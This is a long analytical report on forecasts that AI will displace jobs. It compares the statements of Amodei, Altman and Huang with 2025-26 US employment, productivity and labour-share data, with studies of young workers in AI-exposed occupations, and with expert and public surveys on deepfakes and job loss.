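The economists give no probabilities for their scenarios. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Peter McCrory, one of the economists and Anthropic's head of economics, says the scenarios are "not predetermined". Nearly all of the difference between them appears after 2027, so 2026 employment figures cannot show which one is under way. The model may understate the harm because it leaves out the further job losses that occur when laid-off workers spend less.

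### Amodei's forecast and its revisions

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the most severe forecast with a number and a deadline. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. The US rate was 4.2% at the time, so 10% would mean roughly 10 million more people out of work, and 20% about 27 million. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces what Amodei has said since he made the forecast.

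Work by his own company's economists makes the upper half of that range look unlikely. Their extreme scenario reaches 11.9% at the start of 2030, and none of the variations they report exceeds 15.2%.

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of an underclass of unemployed or very badly paid people. Ojha summarises Amodei's reasons in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*. AI is spreading across all office work at once and, as Hinton also argues, could do the new jobs that would normally appear. It is also advancing from lower to higher levels of ability within each occupation, so it may displace people with weaker cognitive skills in general, for whom retraining is not an obvious remedy.

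Amodei sounded much more hopeful in May 2026, sitting beside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. He said that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%, which will expand to fill their time and make them ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, connects this to the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal.

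To keep everyone employed, customers would have to buy ten times as much. The argument also depends on AI stopping at 90%. At 99%, customers would have to buy a hundred times as much. Amodei himself added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might strain the economy in ways they had not.

The following month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he saw "a decent possibility" of significant, enduring job loss and suggested that it might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The essay does not repeat the 10% to 20% figure. In *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic admits that it cannot say how much displacement to expect.

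Amodei accepts most of Hinton's case, including that income alone will not replace the purpose people find in work. He disagrees that AI companies need to replace workers to make money, because he says customers can choose to do more with the staff they have. He has proposed more specific remedies than Hinton, such as wage insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job, tax incentives for keeping staff, and a basic income paid for by taxes on AI companies or capital gains.

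In July 2026 McCrory wrote that he didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the next year. Lichtenberg presents this as a rebuttal of Amodei, but it counts against only the early end of Amodei's forecast, which extends nearly three years beyond McCrory's.

American politicians have given even larger numbers on weaker evidence. Fore reports that Senator Bernie Sanders warned in October 2025 that automation could displace nearly 100 million American jobs, well over half the total, and that the estimate came partly from ChatGPT. Senator Mark Warner said unemployment among recent graduates could reach 25% in two to three years.

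### Altman, Huang and LeCun

Sam Altman of OpenAI has moved furthest from his earlier forecast. In May 2026 he told a banking conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong". Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) also reports that he thought OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. Hinton similarly overestimated AI's effect on radiologists' jobs.

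Altman's main evidence was his experience of letting an AI answer his messages under the name "Sam's AI". He went back to answering some himself because people cared about dealing with a person. He cited no employment figures, and said that what he had warned about might still happen. He accepts that AI will do a growing part of many jobs, but now doubts that it will replace the people who do them.

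Jensen Huang of Nvidia says that people who think AI destroys jobs have it backwards, because AI can take over some of the tasks in a job without removing the need for the job. He argues that hospitals and software firms have backlogs, so faster work lets them take on more work and hire more people. He still expects some occupations to disappear.

Huang's reasoning about tasks is sound, but his figures should be treated with caution. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) quotes him as saying that radiology posts grew by about 20% in the past few years, whereas an economist estimated that the number of active American radiologists grew by about 10% in ten years. His two example occupations also have unusually large backlogs, unlike call centres, for example. A related objection in the ifeng article is that an employer can respond to the savings from AI by laying off staff instead of expanding.

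Like Hinton, Yann LeCun expects machines to eventually outsmart people, but he doesn't agree that many jobs will be lost for good. He hasn't given a numerical forecast.

### What the speakers stand to gain

Critics have long pointed out that a company leader who says AI will replace half of all junior office staff is also telling investors how valuable the product is. Reassuring forecasts can be profitable too. When Altman spoke in Sydney, OpenAI was preparing to file for a share listing that could value it at $1 trillion. Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei softened his tone in May either because he had changed his mind or because talk of a bloodbath had become too damaging while Anthropic was fighting a lawsuit with the Pentagon. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn lists share listings and public hostility to AI among the pressures on Altman and Amodei. Huang sells chips to firms that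 may hesitate to buy if their employees and governments are frightened.

Either kind of statement could have a motive behind it, so motives can't show which statements are true, and it is more useful to look at the evidence offered. Altman offered an anecdote, Huang cited two favourable occupations, and Amodei made an argument about AI's abilities without publishing a calculation behind his 10% to 20%. The scenarios from Anthropic's economists also come from a company with a stake in the debate, but anyone can change their assumptions and see the result. Acemoglu has pointed out that AI companies are hiring more and more economists, which makes such openness more important. McCrory's willingness to publish findings that don't fit easily with his employer's warnings is a good sign, though his findings also reassure customers.

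### Whether past automation is a guide

Most of these forecasts depend on how much weight to give history. Around 1900 about 40% of American workers were on farms, and now fewer than 2% are. Nobody in 1900 could have listed the jobs their grandchildren would do, so our inability to list the jobs that will follow AI is poor evidence that there won't be any. Employment also recovered for reasons that don't depend on the kind of machine. When something becomes cheaper, people spend the money they save on other things, which somebody has to provide. When machines do most of a process, the part they can't do limits output and becomes more valuable. Even a machine that is better than people at everything has limited time, so its owners will use it where it earns most and leave the rest to people.

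Hinton and Amodei can accept all of this about the past. Farm workers' children moved into offices because tractors could not do office work. Every earlier machine replaced only some human abilities, so there is no past case of a machine that could also learn the new jobs. Amodei adds that the usual adjustment takes time, and AI may advance too quickly for it. Hinton uses bank tellers as an example of successful adjustment, but Lichtenberg notes that their numbers fell sharply over two decades as customers stopped going to branches.

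Limited machine time would protect people's work better than their pay. If an AI can answer a complaint letter for one cent, and a person without AI can answer two or three an hour, no employer would pay that person more than three cents an hour to do it, however busy the machines are elsewhere. To earn more, people would need work that AI does badly or at high cost.

History therefore seems a good guide only while people can do a substantial amount of valuable work that machines can't. Hinton believes physical work will stay human for a long time, which would mean history still applies for the next several years, though a fast enough transition could leave millions of people out of work for years. Acemoglu and Goldman expect history to remain a good guide through the years their forecasts cover. Amodei thinks it could stop being one within a few years, at least for mental work, and the speed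 of AI progress since 2023 makes that harder to dismiss than it was when Acemoglu chose his inputs.

People's preferences could extend the period, as Korinek allows and Altman's experience with his inbox suggests. Many people would want a human teacher, nurse or judge even if a machine did the job as well. But this protects only work where the customer knows who did it and cares, and a patient who gets a polite, accurate answer to a complaint may never ask who wrote it.

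## 2025 and 2026: what has happened to employment

The United States did not have mass unemployment at the end of 2026. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, slightly lower than in May 2025, when Dario Amodei warned that AI could push it to between 10% and 20%. But hiring was weak, and the country lost 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected employers to add 86,000 (Sellers, 2026, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*).

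A loss of 6,000 jobs is tiny in a country with about 160 million people on payrolls, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the figures, called it essentially no change. Monthly changes are often much larger. *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Brown, 2026) reports a fall of 156,000 in February and a rise of 214,000 in March. The BLS also revises its figures, and it cut its count of new jobs in September from 60,000 to 3,000. The average for 2026 is more reliable. It was 71,000 new jobs a month, low by recent standards, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

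Unemployment stayed low partly because few new people were looking for work. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with net immigration near zero, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month was enough to keep the rate from rising. The labour force also shrank by 178,000 people in November. If they had all kept looking for work without success, the rate would have been about 4.1%, the same as in October. A low unemployment rate is therefore weaker evidence of strong demand for workers than it would be if the workforce were growing.

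People who did lose their jobs struggled to find new ones. Unemployment lasted 27.4 weeks on average, the longest since December 2021, even though employers had 7.7 million vacancies in October. An investment strategist quoted by Sellers said that "hiring is on hold, but so are layoffs". Economists call this a low-hire, low-fire market. It protects people who have jobs but makes it hard for others to find one, whether or not AI is a cause.

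### Layoffs that companies blamed on AI

From May 2023 to October 2026, companies announced 208,000 layoffs that they attributed to AI, according to Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs (cited in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month.

The count includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave. An office like the one where Hinton's niece answers complaint letters could lose most of its staff in this way without adding to the total.

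The count of job cuts attributed to AI may also include some that had little to do with it. A chief executive who has to lay people off would rather tell investors that the company is adopting new technology than that sales are poor, a practice critics call AI washing. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40% of all the cuts they announced that month. In October they blamed it for 1,265. AI did not become less capable between those months, which suggests that the figures depend heavily on what companies choose to announce.

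In April, Andy Challenger, of the same firm, described another possibility, that AI is taking the money that paid for workers whether or not it replaces them. If a company cuts 1,000 staff to help pay for data centres, those people have lost their jobs because of AI, even if no software does their work. Hinton instead expects companies to spend on AI first and then recover the money by replacing workers. With companies' AI-related investment passing $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, Challenger's version could explain many layoffs in which no machine took over the work.

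Goldman also estimates that, as of June, AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, counting people whom firms did not hire. If that held all year, employment would have grown by about 82,000 jobs a month without AI instead of 71,000. AI would have reduced job growth by roughly one-seventh. The monthly effect is real but much smaller than the usual revisions to a single month's employment figures.

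AI has also created jobs, mostly in construction. Dong and Briggs estimate that construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, up from 212,000 in June. Even in November, when total employment fell, specialist contractors on commercial buildings added 8,800 jobs. These gains fit Hinton's advice to become a plumber, though he didn't give data-centre construction as a reason. But the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished, and a laid-off graphic designer can't easily take one.

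AI's effect on national employment is probably small partly because most workplaces don't use it. In the Census Bureau's survey, 25% of American workplaces used AI in late 2026. The share was above 60% in computing and publishing.

### Output per hour and the workers' share

If AI were doing a large part of people's work, the economy would need far fewer hours to produce the same amount. For example, if firms produced the same output with 5% fewer hours, output per hour would rise by just over 5%. It actually rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and that figure includes gains from every cause, such as better software and management.

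Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a larger figure. It is the BLS's first estimate of growth in a single quarter, expressed as a yearly rate, so it is much noisier than a comparison over twelve months. Both figures make it unlikely that AI has replaced workers on a mass scale so far. They are compatible with AI saving a lot of time in a few industries, or with people spending the time they save on other work.

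Hinton also predicts that the rich will receive most of the gains. The income figures seem at first to support this. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income from production. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. One percentage point of that income is worth roughly $2,000 a year for each person on a payroll.

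A different official measure of workers' share of income, which covers businesses outside farming, stood at 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. Roytburg (2026) adds in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that company profit margins were at a record high. Average hourly pay rose 3% in the year to November, less than the 3.7% rise in consumer prices in the year to September.

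But most of the decline happened before ChatGPT was released. Michael Barr, an official at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, said in November that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. So the share has fallen by a few points at most since ChatGPT's release, and AI may not have caused all of that.

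Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the record margins largely predate the AI boom. He credits a decade of ordinary automation, investment, and cost-cutting after the pandemic. He thinks new technologies usually favour a few large firms at first. Wages rose during the 1990s internet boom once cheaper software had spread through the economy, but he doesn't think that is guaranteed this time. He also doesn't regard 50% as a floor. Hinton is therefore right about where the gains have been going, but the trend began before the AI boom, and AI has not yet clearly made it worse.

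### A mostly stable mix of jobs

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looked for job displacement in the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations most exposed to it would make up a shrinking share of employment. In an article for Brookings, a Washington think tank, the researchers reported that these shares had been broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

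They also tracked how long people from highly exposed jobs stayed unemployed, and found no change over time. Fortune (2026) reported that, as of February 2026, the occupational mix was still not changing fast enough to signal a massive shift. Martha Gimbel, who runs the lab, said "it just doesn't seem like there's major macroeconomic effects here".

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), a Danish study by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, reached a similar conclusion. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers and customer-support staff, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

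This is strong evidence about early chatbots, but the surveys took place in late 2023 and 2024, when workers mostly used AI to draft text and answer questions and companies could not yet give it long tasks to complete by itself. It is also stronger evidence about people who already have jobs than about those trying to get one.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which handles payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The three Stanford economists followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings from the study that Daron Acemoglu also used for his figure of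 19.9% of tasks.

They found no widespread displacement. Total employment in these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

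This is compatible with the Yale finding, because the fall would barely show in the occupational mix of the whole workforce. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the employees in the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall among those workers is less than 0.7% of all employees, spread over many occupations and three and a half years.

The firms did this mostly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. So the change hardly appears in the count of layoffs blamed on AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Hyman and others that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed college-educated workers in California.

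Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether it matters how people use AI, using Anthropic's data on which tasks people bring to Claude and whether they hand the task over or work on it with the chatbot. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment fell furthest in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over. Scoring one standard deviation higher on this measure, a typical difference between occupations, was associated with about 10% lower employment growth. The figure was about 4% for people aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. Where people mostly worked with the chatbot, employment among the young showed no such decline, and employment of workers in their forties grew slightly faster.

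This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office work should not depend on how people use a chatbot. The economists suggest that new graduates mainly offer knowledge that is already written down, which language models learn from, while experienced workers also know things they picked up on the job. Base pay hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

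On a simple comparison, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. News reports made the growth look faster because the paper's first version, in August 2025, gave 13%, a later one 16%, and the 2026 version 19%. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the first two came from a statistical model that adjusted for what was happening at each firm and the last is the simple comparison.

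### What else could explain the gap

AI spread while several other changes were affecting the same jobs. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher rates make firms more cautious about hiring. Firms had also hired heavily for office and technology jobs during the pandemic. Many people were working from home, which may make it harder to train beginners, and students had lost months of normal teaching.

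Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked how much of the gap remained after accounting for these explanations. The table shows, for two sets of firms, how many percentage points young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
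| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates explain little of the gap. The occupations that suffer most when rates rise, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, so higher rates should have narrowed it. But the economists' measure of sensitivity to rates comes from data before 2020 and suits manufacturing and construction better than office work, so it might miss some of the harm that the 2022 rate increases did to software firms.

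Over-hiring explains a good part of the fall from the peak, but not the gap that has opened since 2022. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones up to mid-2020, then fell by about 30. By November 2022 relative employment had lost the 13 points it gained and was back to its 2018 and 2019 level, and it kept falling for more than three years after that. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, however, that Frank and colleagues found exposed jobs deteriorating before ChatGPT.

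Researchers disagree about how much working from home explains the link between AI exposure and fewer junior jobs. In 2026 Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that accounting for working from home greatly weakened the link. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll records, most of the link remained, so the different data probably explain the disagreement.

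Education is the most serious problem for the study. Adjusting for it cuts the gap by half or more, and three of the four estimates in the last two rows of the table are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The economists reply that this adjustment may remove part of what they are trying to measure, because the jobs that need degrees are largely those that language models can help with. A fair comparison is difficult because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. They also found a gap among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, which worse schooling for graduates can't easily explain.

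The firms in the ADP sample are also larger than average and employ more people in exposed jobs. In a large government survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, while the ADP data gave 13.2 points for a comparable period. Government administrative records do show a similar pattern by age and industry, according to work by Tucker that the economists cite.

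Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call these patterns descriptive in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), and say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. That seems right. AI likely caused some of the decline, since the decline follows the handing over of tasks to AI, but the national effect is probably well below 19%.

### Call centres

Hinton's prediction should come true first in call centres, where much of the work is routine and rising demand is unlikely to protect jobs. Thompson, in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, gives customer service agents and software developers as examples of the exposed jobs in which the Stanford team first found a decline among young workers. Goldman's economists also see AI holding down employment in customer service, marketing, graphic design and parts of the technology industry. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment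 Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that a Goldman memo circulating in late October had already described the effect as spreading beyond technology firms to finance, telecoms and administrative services.

Neither piece of evidence shows that the occupation is close to disappearing. But layoffs would be a poor measure of its decline, because call centres have high staff turnover. If 30% of the workers leave every year and the manager replaces none of them, the workforce roughly halves in two years without any layoffs. Many companies also serve American customers from call centres in the Philippines or India. If AI takes those calls first, American payroll records will not show the job losses.

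Hinton gave no date for his claim that AI will replace all call-centre workers, so it can't yet be proved wrong. The evidence up to 2026 supports the view that AI is replacing some of them, but not that it will replace them all. Customers with unusual problems still reach a person, and no national figures show the occupation disappearing.

### Software engineering

Software is the harder test because AI has improved so much at it. According to figures that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems on a software engineering benchmark in 2023 and 71.7% a year later. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

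Young programmers have done badly over the same period. Goldman found that unemployment among young technology workers had risen above the rate for technology workers in general. The causes are especially hard to separate in technology, because firms there hired heavily during the pandemic and depend on cheap borrowing. A tax change in 2022 also stopped American firms from deducting the full cost of developing software in the year they paid it. The wider gap among young workers doesn't depend on this industry, however, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate hardly changed when they left out computer occupations.

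For some time after ChatGPT appeared, average pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew faster than for older developers. This could reflect healthy demand for young developers, but the average would also rise if firms had stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match, according to a September 2026 account from MIT's business school. Software also has to be designed, tested, reviewed and approved, and faster coding does not speed up those stages.

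A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If coding takes a share *c* of the time needed for a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, the total time falls to

$$1 - c + \frac{c}{2.8}.$$

With 30% more releases from the same staff, each release takes $1/1.3$, or 77%, of the time it did before, so *c* is about 36%. This is only an illustration, because the 180% is an upper figure and more code does not always mean faster work. But it suggests why firms still need engineers when AI writes much of their code.

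The downloads support Hinton on a different point. He has assumed that demand for software, like demand for complaint letters, won't grow much when it becomes cheaper. If extra programmes attract few extra users, cheaper software will save fewer jobs than optimists hope. But downloads exclude the programmes that companies write for their own use, where much of the unmet demand probably is.

### Waiting for a recession

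Hiring freezes can continue for years while a company's business is growing. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that firms have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, when they have to cut costs anyway. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he now expects AI to displace about 9% of workers, up from the 6% to 7% Goldman forecast in 2025. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects the low-hire, low-fire market to last another year.

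If Briggs is right, the calm job market of 2026 is weaker evidence against Hinton than it looks, because the year lacked the conditions under which firms usually replace people. If layoffs came during a recession, AI's effect would also be hard to separate from the recession's. However, a forecast that layoffs are just late is hard to disprove, and Hinton has defended his forecast about radiologists similarly. A recession in which exposed occupations lost no more jobs than others would be good evidence against the forecast of delayed layoffs.

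A downturn would probably hurt older workers more than the hiring freeze has. Employers seem to be keeping their experienced staff, but *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers displaced by AI take about five weeks longer to find a job, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most.

### Scoring the prediction for 2026

On CNN in December 2025, Hinton predicted that in 2026 AI would become capable of replacing "many, many jobs". He was mostly right about AI's capabilities, which improved a great deal during the year, most visibly in software. Even in 2025, AI matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks, according to a study by Patwardhan and others that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite.

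The doubtful part of Hinton's claim is that it covers whole jobs. A model may do a day's programming well, but the figures on software releases suggest that a large part of a programmer's job remains. His claim is probably true for call-centre staff who handle only routine requests, because those tasks are nearly the whole job. For most other occupations, nobody has shown that AI could do the whole job, and a 25% adoption rate among workplaces means that few employers have seriously tested this.

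Some headlines gave the prediction as millions of jobs disappearing by 2026, and at least in that form, it failed. Goldman's estimate of 11,000 jobs a month would come to 132,000 in a year, so AI's effect would have to be about 15 times as large to reach two million. Hinton didn't make that prediction on CNN, but that autumn he had said AI would create massive unemployment. He gave no date, and by November 2026 massive unemployment had not begun.

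Hinton's more cautious remark to Steven Bartlett in June 2025 has held up better. He said that graduates were already struggling to find work and that AI might explain only part of it. Since then the gap for young people in jobs exposed to AI has widened, and economists still can't say how much AI has contributed.

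## 2023 to 2026: how surveys and forecasting panels rate the same dangers

Surveys can show how unusual Hinton's expectations are, even though the employment figures for 2026 cannot settle who will be right about the 2030s. Researchers have questioned AI specialists, economists, practised forecasters and the public about fakes and lost jobs. Some ran expert surveys, in which many people in a field fill in a questionnaire once or every few years. Others ran forecasting panels, whose members repeatedly estimate the probability of specific events by specific dates, so their answers can be scored later. Nobody asked either kind of group about Hinton's exact statements, so each comparison relies on the question closest to what he said.

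### Fakes

In October 2023, five months after Hinton left Google, the Berkeley research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published the year before in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The group asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years.

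The largest share of researchers, 86%, thought the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. For AI that manipulates large-scale trends in public opinion, the closest item to Hinton's targeted persuasion, 79% said the same. So did 71% for AI that worsens inequality by benefiting some people far more than others, which is close to Hinton's claim that the gains will go to the rich. None of the five scenarios that worried the most researchers was about job loss.

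These answers date from 2023. By early 2026, the AI Impacts blog listed a reanalysis of that data and a note on methods, but no results from a newer survey. The best evidence on what AI researchers think therefore predates Hinton's strongest statements about jobs.

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) at the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked AI experts and the public the same questions for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States between August and October that year. They defined an expert as anyone whose work related to AI and who had written or presented something at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024.

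| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very concerned about AI being used to impersonate people | 78% | 65% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Extremely or very concerned about AI leading to job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Expect AI to have a negative effect on elections over 20 years | 50% | 61% |
| Expect AI to have a negative effect on the news people get over 20 years | 50% | 56% |
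| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |

Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI's overall effect on the country to be positive, compared with 17% of the public. But the experts were more pessimistic than the public about its effect on elections and news. Hinton's view that AI is bad for elections is therefore common in his own field, even among people who are otherwise optimistic about AI.

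None of these questions is only about political deepfakes. Impersonation also includes scams that use cloned voices, and inaccurate information also includes chatbots' unintentional mistakes. An expert who expects AI to harm elections might be thinking of forged videos, targeted advertising, or a loss of trust.

The World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting, surveys a wider group. Each year it asks executives, academics and officials around the world about some 33 global risks and ranks them over the next two years and the next ten. About 1,500 people answered for the 2024 report. Misinformation and disinformation, counted as one risk, came first over two years and fifth over ten. It came first over two years again in 2025, when more than 900 people took part, according to IISD's *Environmental Risks Dominate Ten-Year Horizon*, and it stayed fifth over ten.

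The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, based on more than 1,300 responses, ranked misinformation and disinformation second in its two-year outlook, down from first and behind economic confrontation between countries. In the ten-year outlook, they rose to fourth. Both changes are small, and a risk can drop in the ranking without people worrying about it less if concern about another risk, such as a trade war, grows.

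The same survey separately lists "adverse outcomes of AI", which ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest gap between the two rankings of any risk. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents either see such outcomes as distant or count them under more immediate risks such as misinformation. The second explanation matters for a comparison with Hinton because someone who fears AI fakes could choose either item or both.

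The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a research review, not a survey, written by a large group of scientists under Yoshua Bengio. It isn't entirely independent of Hinton, who was a senior adviser on the 2025 edition. It describes studies in which people mistook an AI's text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation, and mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. But it found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread outside the laboratory, and it puts AI's share of the social media content flagged as misleading at about 1%. It supports Hinton's view that fakes are getting harder to tell from real recordings, but stops well short of his claim that they are corrupting elections.

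They give more space than Hinton to sexual images made without consent. By one estimate they cite, 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, and in a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said somebody had made intimate images of them without consent. In 2023, Margaret Mitchell accused Hinton of skipping over this harm, among others, and the AI Impacts item about false information covers little of it.

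### Concern is not a probability

The 86% figure is the share of respondents who chose one of the top two levels of concern about a flood of fakes, not the researchers' estimate of how likely one is. Grace and colleagues point out that a respondent might choose those levels because a scenario seems especially likely, especially disastrous, or both, and that they can't separate these reasons with their data.

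Suppose one economist sees a 90% chance that AI will destroy a million jobs, and another sees a 5% chance that it will destroy 18 million. Multiplying the probability by the loss gives 900,000 jobs in both cases. They might tick the same box on a questionnaire, although the first thinks a modest loss is likely and the second thinks there will almost certainly be none.

In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher put the chance that advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. There is no such figure for fakes or unemployment, so it is unknown how likely these researchers thought either one was.

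The World Economic Forum's question avoids part of the ambiguity because it asks only for the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk, according to its report. A respondent who thinks misinformation would be terrible but is not very likely should still rank it high. The ranking therefore reflects how bad people think misinformation is much more than whether they expect it to get worse.

Among Pew's experts, 39% expected fewer jobs, but only 25% were highly concerned about job loss. At least 14% therefore expected fewer jobs without being highly concerned. Perhaps they expected the loss to be small or gradual, or thought people would be better off with less work. Hinton both expects job losses and worries about them, as did at most a quarter of the experts.

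About 55% of the AI researchers asked also said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can hold this view and still think deepfakes deserve extreme concern, if the misunderstandings are about other risks, such as robots rebelling as they do in films.

### Jobs

Pew asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. Among experts, 39% said fewer, 33% said not much difference and 19% said more. The public was much more pessimistic, with 64% expecting fewer jobs and 5% expecting more.

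Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a repeat survey of the public, conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026. Worry about work had grown, with 71% of 3,488 adults now expecting fewer jobs. General concern had hardly changed, with 52% more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51% two years earlier.

The answer "fewer jobs" covers losses of any size. A respondent who expects the country to have 10,000 fewer jobs in 2044 gives the same answer as one who expects 50 million fewer. Someone who expects the "massive unemployment" Hinton describes would also answer "fewer", but most people who give that answer may not expect anything close to it.

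When asked about particular occupations, 73% of both groups expected fewer cashiers, and half of the experts expected fewer software engineers. But 62% of experts expected fewer truck drivers and 60% expected fewer factory workers, although Hinton thinks AI will take a long time to replace physical work. Driving a truck needs less manual skill than plumbing, so these answers may not conflict with his advice to become a plumber. The experts were split on call centres, his favourite example. When Pew asked how AI today compared with people who work in customer service, 42% of experts thought it would do better and 38% thought it would do worse. Only 19% of the public thought it would do better.

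In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, surveyed 350 experts about AI. Their top concerns included labour market disruption, the weakening of democracy and the influence of AI companies over the governments meant to oversee them (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, 2026). This is another measure of concern, with no estimate of probability or job losses.

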